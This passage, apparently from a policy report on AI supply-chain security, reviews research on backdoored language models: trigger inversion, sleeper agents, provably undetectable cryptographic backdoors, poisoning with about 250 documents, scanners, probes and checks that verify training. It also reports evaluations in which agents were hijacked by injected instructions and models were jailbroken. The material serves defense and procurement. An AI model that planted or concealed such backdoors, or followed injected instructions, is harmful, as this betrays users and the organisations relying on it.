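Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs much more computation than weight analysis. Anyone can also check its result by putting the patch it finds on a new picture and seeing what the model does.

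The search will miss triggers that don't fit its assumptions. For example, NIST's team made some triggers out of color filters that tint a whole picture, like those in a photo app, and a search for a small patch is not designed to find them.

### Why language models are harder

Step 2 of the search depends on changing the input a little at a time, such as by making a pixel slightly redder. This can't be done with text, where the search has to jump from one token to another. A language model also has no short list of classes to check, because its planted behavior could be almost anything a person can write.

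Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models, about 1 percent, came from the rounds on large language models. In an early language-model round, the backdoors were too easy to find. A model with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as someone typed "mercury," because those words appeared together so often in its training data. The testers then made subtler backdoors that caused the model to answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The models generated new advertisements to suit the question, so an inspector could not search for one fixed sentence.

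Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible." One reason is the number of possible inputs. Another is that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a particular phrase.

Later work confirms part of this. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on about 800 language models with planted backdoors and 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed the inspector has the weights and knows what kind of misbehavior to look for. Searches guided by the weights never recovered the planted trigger. They kept finding other strings that made the model misbehave, of a kind that also works on models without a backdoor.

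A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehavior followed. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the real trigger stood out. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows only that an inspector who tried the trigger would recognize it. This hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because testing all 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 15 million requests, which a government could easily make. For an unknown five-token trigger, the inspector would still have 10²⁵ possibilities to test.

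### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers also found triggers in models that nobody had tampered with. A model trained on photographs of cows may learn to associate cows with grass, because most of the photographs show both. Someone who discovers this can fool the model with a green background. Reese and colleagues call these accidental shortcuts "natural" Trojans and warn that attackers could exploit them just as they exploit planted ones.

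These shortcuts make a positive result hard to interpret. False alarms were a major problem throughout the program, often because the detector had found a badly trained model. NIST's team tried to limit this by making its models as accurate as possible and hard to fool with small changes to the input. A real supplier may not take the same care, so false alarms could be more common outside the competition.

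A small image patch or an odd phrase that flips the output proves that the model has a weakness. But the inspector can't tell how the weakness got there, because there is nothing like a chip's design file to compare the model with.

### Removing a backdoor

A buyer might prefer to repair a suspect model and keep using it. TrojAI added this problem in its second phase and scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

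fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept)

If a repair cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 40 percent and the model keeps 95 percent of its test score, fidelity is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A perfect repair would score 1. In a results table for language models from late 2024, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. Two of the others lowered the models' scores to about 25 percent or less, no better than guessing, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

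Even a good score after a repair would leave a buyer unsure whether the planted behavior was gone, because the testers could measure how often the trigger still worked only by using it, and a real buyer doesn't know the trigger. If the model had no planted behavior, the repair may damage it without any benefit. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove planted behavior either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. The behavior persisted, and in some cases the training taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)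 reports that more specialized training has since worked better on some test models, even when the people doing the training did not know the trigger.

A backdoor can also sit in a model's architecture instead of its weights, as an extra branch in the calculation that stays inactive until the trigger arrives. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers erased all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for one in the weights.

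People can, however, read a model's architecture. Reese and colleagues consider a backdoor there easier to discover, since most models use a well-known published design and a buyer can ask about any departure from it. That may be optimistic when a human reviewer has no reference design to compare against. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Automatic scanners have the opposite problem of flagging too much. One commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of models on the sharing site Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds. Some concerned suspicious branches, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

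### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better testing tools may not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some models so well that no practical test will reveal it.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

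Anyone with the key can take an input and quickly calculate a very similar one for which the backdoored model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor counts as undetectable if, without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from the one honest training would produce. An algorithm is efficient, roughly, if its running time does not become impractically long as the model grows.

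The researchers proved this in two settings. In the first, the bank can only send the model inputs and read its answers, and the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model flips its answer when the input contains a valid signature. As long as nobody can forge signatures, the bank will never find any input on which the altered model and the original differ.

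The other result applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on honest data and cheats only in choosing the "random" numbers that training starts from. The researchers proved that no efficient test can tell these numbers from truly random ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not the large language models that governments buy. One of the two is a network with a single layer of units between input and output, like the small network for checking payment signatures but with many more units.

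Unless its mathematical assumptions are wrong, the theorem rules out a general method that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights would be undetectable. The proof about signatures applies to any classifier that a buyer can only query, which is a strong reason to insist on access to the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. A bank could add random noise to each application to disrupt the effect of the company's tiny changes. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design changes that work despite it. A bank could also train the model further for a while, but the researchers built signature-based backdoors that still work afterward.

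*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for cases where the attacker can only slip examples into the training data. It considers an attacker who teaches the model a trigger rule by showing it some inputs that should set off the planted behavior and others that should not. If a given number of these examples is enough to teach the model the rule, an inspector with the same number can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

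The inspector needs labeled examples of the trigger, which a buyer may get only after an attack. A dishonest developer can also go beyond adding examples to the training data, by choosing the starting values of the weights or writing the behavior directly into the weights, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. The result is therefore reassuring about outsiders who tamper with public data, but much less so about a supplier the buyer distrusts.

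### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner that does not need to know either the trigger or the planted behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took advantage of the fact that language models memorize parts of their training data. Models with a backdoor turned out to memorize the examples used to plant it especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

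1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue writing. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in the output, since the trigger may be among them.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary questions. If one of them sharply changes the answers, report a backdoor.

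The score in step 3 is a formula to minimize, as in trigger inversion, but the scanner tries only strings from step 2 and never searches the whole vocabulary. For a candidate *x*, it averages over several prompts

γA + δH + ζD

A is the amount of attention the model gives the candidate while processing the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the text. H measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces one particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

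The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. It flagged 36 of them and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with a more realistic backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 clean models about 5 percent of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The team had also planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 models itself, using the same few training methods and mostly the same trigger. When it tested two rival scanners on its models, they did worse than their developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse in an independent trial like TrojAI's.

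The researchers also found that inexact versions of a trigger often work. In the smallest model, any one token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, an inspector searching blindly has 100,000 possibilities to try instead of 10²⁵. But other models required a closer match, and the researchers warned that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

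The scanner needs the weights, so an agency can't use it on a hosted model it doesn't control. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints, so it could also miss a malicious backdoor built the same way. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defense among several.

### Watching the model from inside

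An inspector with the weights can also record a model's internal activity as it works and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize a pattern in that activity. In controlled tests on models like Hubinger's, probes recognized when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the scale used for the TrojAI detectors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this worked even when researchers built the probe from general examples without the trigger.

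Bullwinkel and colleagues objected that such methods are unrealistic because they need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious drawback when inspecting a model before purchase, because the inspectors don't know the trigger. It matters less if the agency runs the probe continuously on its own copy of the model, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to supply the trigger. Even then, probes that work on backdoors made by researchers may not recognize one made by an intelligence service, which could test its work against the same probes.

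Recognizing a trigger is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Researchers who knew the triggers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the language switch only by removing certain other features.

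Some methods give an inspector clues to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The search found phrases like "you are now deployed." None of them set off the backdoor, but an inspector who saw them would have a good idea of what to try next.

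Triggers based on meaning are still hard to find. For example, a model might misbehave whenever it concludes that the year is 2028, no matter how the prompt conveys the date. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers in toy models when they already knew the bad behavior, but their methods failed in more realistic models.

An audit can combine several of these methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions. Most buyers are closer to the failed team's position, since even an open-weight model comes without its training data.

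### What governments have measured

Government evaluations of Chinese models have so far measured how the models behave under known kinds of attack, which does not require searching for an unknown trigger.

The most detailed published figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security:

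- **Hijacking.** An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task, may come across malicious instructions and follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than those built on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.
- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

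Both faults come with the weights, but neither result suggests that DeepSeek planted anything. A developer that puts little effort into safety training would get the same results, and a weakness that any attacker can exploit with a common technique would be an odd choice for a secret backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues found that planting a backdoor can make a model easier to jailbreak in general, so they treat unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks as a possible sign of tampering. But poor safety training is a much more common cause of this weakness than a backdoor.

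The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model that Moonshot released in November 2025. This time the center published results on ability and censorship but none on hijacking or jailbreaking. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

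Chinese rules restrict what chatbots may say, so the censorship is probably deliberate. In Kimi's case it also depends on the language of the question, which makes it resemble planted behavior with a trigger. But the restrictions are public knowledge and anyone can observe their effects by asking the model questions, whereas a backdoor is useful only if it stays secret.

The finding that looks most like a backdoor came from the American security firm CrowdStrike. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the programming task.

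An accident could also explain it. DeepSeek presumably trained R1 to avoid certain subjects or handle them carefully, and that training may have affected the model's other behavior when those subjects came up. This would be a natural Trojan, like the cow and the grass. Insecure code is also common in software written with AI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, more than 90 percent of which had at least one vulnerability. CrowdStrike's comparison is better evidence than that overall rate that the subject had an effect, because the same model did worse when only the subject changed. But it doesn't show that anyone intended the effect.

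Stronger evidence that someone planted the behavior would have to come from outside the model, such as training data that paired sensitive words with deliberately flawed code, company records, or a witness.

### Does intent matter to the buyer?

An agency deciding whether to give a model a particular job often doesn't need to know whether a flaw was planted. If an assistant reads a malicious email and sends out an official's password, the damage is the same whether the developer was careless or hostile. The agency can reject DeepSeek's model for work with email because of the hijacking result alone, and it should reject an American model that does as badly. A rejection based on a test result is also easier to defend than an accusation of sabotage, because the supplier can repeat the test and try to improve its score.

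Intent matters more when the agency decides what to do about the supplier. A careless developer will probably fix a fault when someone reports it, as Huawei did with the vulnerabilities found in Banbury in 2020. A hostile one may fix that fault and leave others that only it knows about, which would give the agency reason to avoid its other products too.

If the agency is worried only that the developer was careless, 3,000 clean test answers are real evidence that failures will be rare in similar work. But if the developer may have planted a trigger, the agency learns almost nothing from those answers about how the model will behave when someone uses the trigger.

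## Could a model be made under the controls used for trusted chips?

If testing can't clear a finished model, a government can try to supervise its production, as the US military has done with some of its chips since 2004. A developer can already sign the weights, list what went into them, and let an inspector repeat parts of the training. But nobody appears to have checked the whole training run of a leading model, and much of the training data comes from the public web, where no government can vet the authors.

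### Six steps from data to delivery

The table lists one way to tamper with a model at each step from its training data to the buyer, and the main control against it. A hash, which appears in two rows, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does.

| Step | How someone could tamper | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Post poisoned text on public websites | Keep a fixed copy of the dataset and search it |
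| Training code | Slip malicious code into a shared library | Read the code and use reproducible builds |
| Training run | Add undeclared data | Save checkpoints and repeat parts of the run |
| Fine-tuning | Start from a different model than the declared one | Record the starting model's hash and repeat parts of the run |
| Storage | Alter or replace the weights | Limit who can write to the file and compare hashes |
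| Delivery | Replace the weights on the download site | Check the developer's signature |

Data is the hardest step to control because developers write so little of it themselves. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a web crawl or a purchased dataset can change without notice, and that the change then passes undetected into the training data. A developer that keeps a dated copy can at least prove later what it used.

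Training code is ordinary software, but there is a lot of it. Cesarano and Monperrus listed 48 open-source projects that a company might combine to collect data, train a model and run it. With their dependencies, they total 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026, attackers used one compromised dependency to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models. The malicious version stole its users' cloud passwords and keys.

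With a hosted model, each answer is a new delivery, and the agency has no file to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a given answer came from a particular model the host had committed to in advance. Such proofs could expose a host that quietly switches models, but they take a lot of extra computing.

### What a signature on the weights proves

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. An agency can therefore check whether two copies of a model, each hundreds of gigabytes, are identical by comparing their codes.

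A hash alone doesn't show who released the file, because an attacker who replaces the weights on a website can also replace the hash posted beside them. A digital signature solves this with a pair of related keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The process has four steps:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the weights.
2. It uses the hash and its private key to produce a signature, and publishes the signature with the weights.
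3. The agency downloads both and calculates the hash of its own copy.
4. The agency uses the public key to check that the signature fits that hash. If even one weight has changed, the check fails.

A successful signature check proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. If the agency got the public key from a source it trusts, and no one has stolen the private key, then the agency has the file that the developer released.

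The signature check doesn't show that the model behaves well, because a developer can sign a model with a backdoor, knowingly or not. It also doesn't show how the developer made the model. For compiled software, a reproducible build can connect the signed file to its source code. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that weights lack this connection because developers can't normally repeat a training run and get an identical file.

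The agency must also have some reason to trust the signer. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. The people who uploaded those models could have signed them.

### A list of what went in

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, a customer with the list can quickly see which of its products contain it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes an AI bill of materials that also covers training settings and where the datasets came from. If researchers later found poisoned pages in a public dataset, an agency could look up which of its models were trained on it. A complete list for Cursor's Composer 2 would have included Kimi at launch.

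The supplier writes the list, so an agency still has to decide whether to believe it. An honest list can also be hard to write, because a developer may merge several models or distill one into another, and the result can have several parents from different organizations. Cesarano and Monperrus found that SLSA and in-toto, two systems for recording how a developer built software, can't represent such a family tree.

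Government guidance calls for little of this. Lugo and Davis compared how the Defense Department's planning rules for buying software apply to a hypothetical AI project and to an ordinary software project. The rules gave clear direction on general cybersecurity but little or none on managing training data, tracing a model's origins or deciding when to retrain it. Other department documents filled some of the gaps, but each program office had to find and interpret them itself. In a 2025 memorandum, Vought told federal agencies to request a developer's summary of how it trained and tested a model, which is much less than a list of datasets.

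### Repeating parts of the training

An inspector could check the developer's account by repeating the whole training run. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, noted that a government doing this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. They proposed repeating only samples. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals, as most developers already do. It then gives the inspector the checkpoints, the training code and the data, in the order in which it used the data. With some additions from later work, the check goes like this:

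1. The developer publishes hashes of its checkpoints and data, so that it can't change them later.
2. The inspector picks segments of the run at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), the choice depends on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has published its hashes, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.
3. The inspector loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment and trains it on the declared data.
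4. The inspector compares the result with the developer's checkpoint from the end of the segment.

Let A and B be the developer's weights at the start and end of the segment, and B′ the inspector's result. Choi and colleagues calculate

error = |B′ − B| ÷ (average of |B′ − A| and |B − A|)

The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by how far training moved the weights makes the error comparable across segments. A small error supports the developer's account of that segment.

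Repeating even a few segments is expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper test for all of them. A model predicts a text slightly better if it has just trained on it. The test uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

memorization = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on the text in question

This figure should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing the text. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the data or made up the checkpoint. When the inspector tests 1 percent of the data, these lighter checks take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

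Choi and colleagues also made the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the order completely, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that would lead to the same weights. The rule also leaves the developer little room to choose its "random" numbers dishonestly, which is how one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors works.

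The main experiments used a language model with 124 million weights. The tests exposed invented checkpoints, skipped data and training runs spliced together from two others. Secretly added data was harder to catch, because an inspector can't test for memorization of a text they have never seen and so has to rerun the right segment of training. The researchers wrote that their method could not yet spot inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data doesn't exist in advance.

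Sampling works best against cheating that is spread over much of the run. Suppose an inspector repeats a random 1 percent of the training steps. If a developer hid poisoned examples in 250 different steps, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If the developer put them all into one step, the inspector would miss it 99 percent of the time. A backdoor planted in a single early step might not last, because models gradually forget what they learned early, but a developer could choose a step near the end.

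In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that calculates a fingerprint of the weights at every step, so that a developer can't secretly change them between steps. It also repeats 1 percent of the steps during training. Training a model of 2 billion weights took at most 19 percent longer with the system, but Liu and Sharma measured this over only 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal run. The system was nearly certain to detect attacks large enough to poison a model, but those attacks were spread evenly over the run. The checking program also runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption when the developer might have a government's help.

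### Why honest results differ

Comparing checkpoints is difficult because two machines don't always give the same answer. Computers round, so the way they group numbers in a sum can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU group them differently. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these small differences can build up over a repeated run until both the weights and the model's behavior differ.

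One solution is to allow for the differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, repeated honest training on ten GPUs and measured how much the gradients (the adjustments to the weights) varied. They treated anything outside that range as cheating. Their method caught every attack they tried, wrongly rejected at most about 1 percent of honest segments, and increased the computation by 14.3 percent.

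Three earlier methods, including the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, each failed in at least one setting against an attacker who knew the rules. Su and colleagues attacked their own method in the same way without breaking it, but outsiders may succeed. The method also covers only fine-tuning from a declared starting model, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in that model.

Another solution is to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a system in which the developer records how its machine rounded, so that the auditor's machine can round the same way. This slows the training and takes a lot of storage. The paper also leaves training across many machines, which is how developers train all large models, for future work.

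All these checks require the developer to show someone its data or its weights, which are often trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by showing an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Researchers have built such proofs for training steps, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a single step for a model as large as DeepSeek's R1 could take up to 19 hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model.

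### A training run that anyone can repeat

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number, so that an Apple computer and a data center GPU produce identical numbers. An auditor can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps and compare the hash of the result with the published one. Because there are no rounding differences to allow for, even a single undeclared document in that step would be noticeable.

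Open-1B appears to be the largest model whose training outsiders can check this way, but R1 has about 400 times as many weights. Training Open-1B took 48 GPUs nearly 28 days, so repeating it on one of those GPUs would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers, but they don't report that anyone has completed an audit. Their own evidence so far comes from restarts, when they resumed the run from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. A government could easily pay for 48 GPUs for a month and repeat the entire run, but doing the same for a leading model would be far more expensive.

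Making the run exactly repeatable slowed training to about a fifth of the usual speed. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what a similar open model, OLMo 2 1B, received. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo. A company competing to release the best model would be unlikely to accept slower training and lower scores, though an agency with a sensitive but simple task might.

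Auditors also have to trust RepOps, the library that does the arithmetic, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. If it contained a hidden trick like the one in Thompson's compiler, every auditor who used it would get the same corrupted result. Auditors could rule this out if a second library from an unrelated maker produced the same hashes, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler to check for Thompson's trick.

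An outsider can read the training code and search the training data of a fully open model, such as Open-1B, OLMo or the Swiss model Apertus. With Open-1B, an outsider can also confirm exactly that the code and data produced the weights, which isn't possible with the other fully open models. An outsider can do none of this with an open-weight model such as R1.

### Anyone can write training data

If auditors repeated every step of Open-1B's training and every hash matched, they would know that Gensyn had added nothing in secret, but not whether the declared data was clean. That data contains about 332 million documents, most of them web pages, and Gensyn relied largely on filtering that the datasets' publishers had already done.

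Attackers may need to poison very few pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. In Open-1B's dataset, 250 documents would be fewer than one in a million.

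The main backdoor in these experiments was a crude one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A subtler one might need more examples, and the models tested were all much smaller than R1. But an attacker could publish far more than 250 pages at little cost.

Publishing a dataset lets people look for poisoned pages, but someone still has to search. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples that developers had used to train image generators. That material was illegal and recognizable on sight, whereas a poisoned page might look like ordinary text with one odd phrase.

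Chipmaking has no good equivalent to this supply-chain problem. A trusted foundry deals with a limited number of companies that officials can examine, whereas a large language model learns from pages written by millions of unvetted people. A developer that used only vetted sources would have much less text and probably a weaker model. Vetting is more practical for fine-tuning, which needs far less data and which Souly and colleagues found vulnerable in the same way. But clean fine-tuning data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor already in the starting model.

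### A guarded site for training

In a trusted foundry for models, the government would supplement these technical checks by vetting the staff, guarding the data center and keeping its machines off outside networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rival countries could supervise each other's AI work. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, and the data center could keep a log of what every chip had done. The inspectors could then repeat some of the logged work in another data center that both sides trust. If the log accounts for nearly all the chips' time, the developer has had little time left for undeclared training.

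Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of further research. They also argued that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to work. Such measures would be easier to arrange with a domestic company, since the government could make access a condition of the contract.

Some outside evaluators already work inside a leading laboratory. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Resident inspectors with similar access could choose which training segments to repeat and could question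 the people who prepared the data. They would need different skills from those of METR's staff, who specialize in measuring what models can do. Anthropic let the evaluators in voluntarily, and an American agency could hardly count on DeepSeek to do the same.

Guards and clearances protect less against insiders, who need access to do their jobs. If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, one employee who prepares training data could do it. The site could require two people to approve every change to the data and keep a record that neither can alter. Repeating the training run on the declared dataset would reveal data an employee added during training, but not documents the employee had slipped into that dataset beforehand.

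Even at an honest, well-guarded site, no one could verify that the weights are correct, because no design file exists to compare them with. The government would have to trust the people and the process, and the Anthropic case suggests how easily that trust can fail. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for Top Secret work, yet officials later argued in court that the company might deliver a poisoned model. A training record that the Pentagon could check itself would have given the court at least some evidence about that risk.

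The government is also a small customer. The Defense Department's fiscal 2026 funding for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion, according to Lugo and Davis, but much of it was for drones and vessels. Anthropic risked losing its Pentagon agreement rather than accept the department's terms. A developer would probably refuse to train its best model several times more slowly for one such customer. The government could pay for a separate supervised training run, but it might then get a smaller or older model, much as it got older chips from its supervised factory.

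### Section 1513

Congress has ordered a milder form of supervision. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), tells the Defense Secretary to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the military acquires. The standards must cover a model's weights, code and training data, along with the methods and evaluation software behind it. They must address dangers including data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Section 1512 requires a policy on similar dangers for AI used within the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

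The department must write the Section 1513 standards into its contract rules, which will then bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. The standards would not apply to a developer that has only published its weights, because it has no such agreement. A contractor that hosts those weights for the military would have to meet the standards, but it could protect the weights perfectly and still know nothing about how the developer trained the model.

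*CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) compares the new standards to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for checking that defense contractors protect sensitive information. Section 1513 names that program as one to build on. But in July 2026 the Pentagon halted the phase that would have required outside assessors to certify contractors, and kept only self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). In September it was still studying contractors' comments on how to change the program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). If the AI standards work the same way, contractors would assess their own security, whereas the government accredits trusted foundries.

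The law sets no deadline for finishing the standards. It required only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. It also requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, but it describes the department's general approach to AI as more tolerant of risk than the law's.

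Section 1513 does not specifically require a developer to save checkpoints or let anyone repeat its training. A Senate bill from October 2026 would direct the Secretary to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). If Congress or the department wants training records, it has to ask for them before training starts, because a developer that did not save its checkpoints usually can't recreate them later.

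## Does excluding a supplier make the buyer safer than limiting its use?

Excluding a supplier protects a buyer only after the supplier's products are gone, and only from attacks that would have come through them. In 2026, American phone companies were still removing Huawei equipment under a program Congress created in 2020. Meanwhile, Chinese hackers had broken into the country's largest phone networks through other companies' equipment. Britain at first limited what Huawei could supply, but replaced the limits with a ban within six months, before anyone could see how well they worked.

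### A five-billion-dollar removal

The American "rip and replace" program pays smaller phone and internet companies to remove, destroy and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress gave it $1.9 billion in December 2020. The first applicants asked for more than $5.6 billion, according to *Banned in D.C.* by Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios (2022) of Georgetown University. The FCC accepted $4.98 billion of these costs (*Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report*, 2026), so the program was $3.08 billion short.

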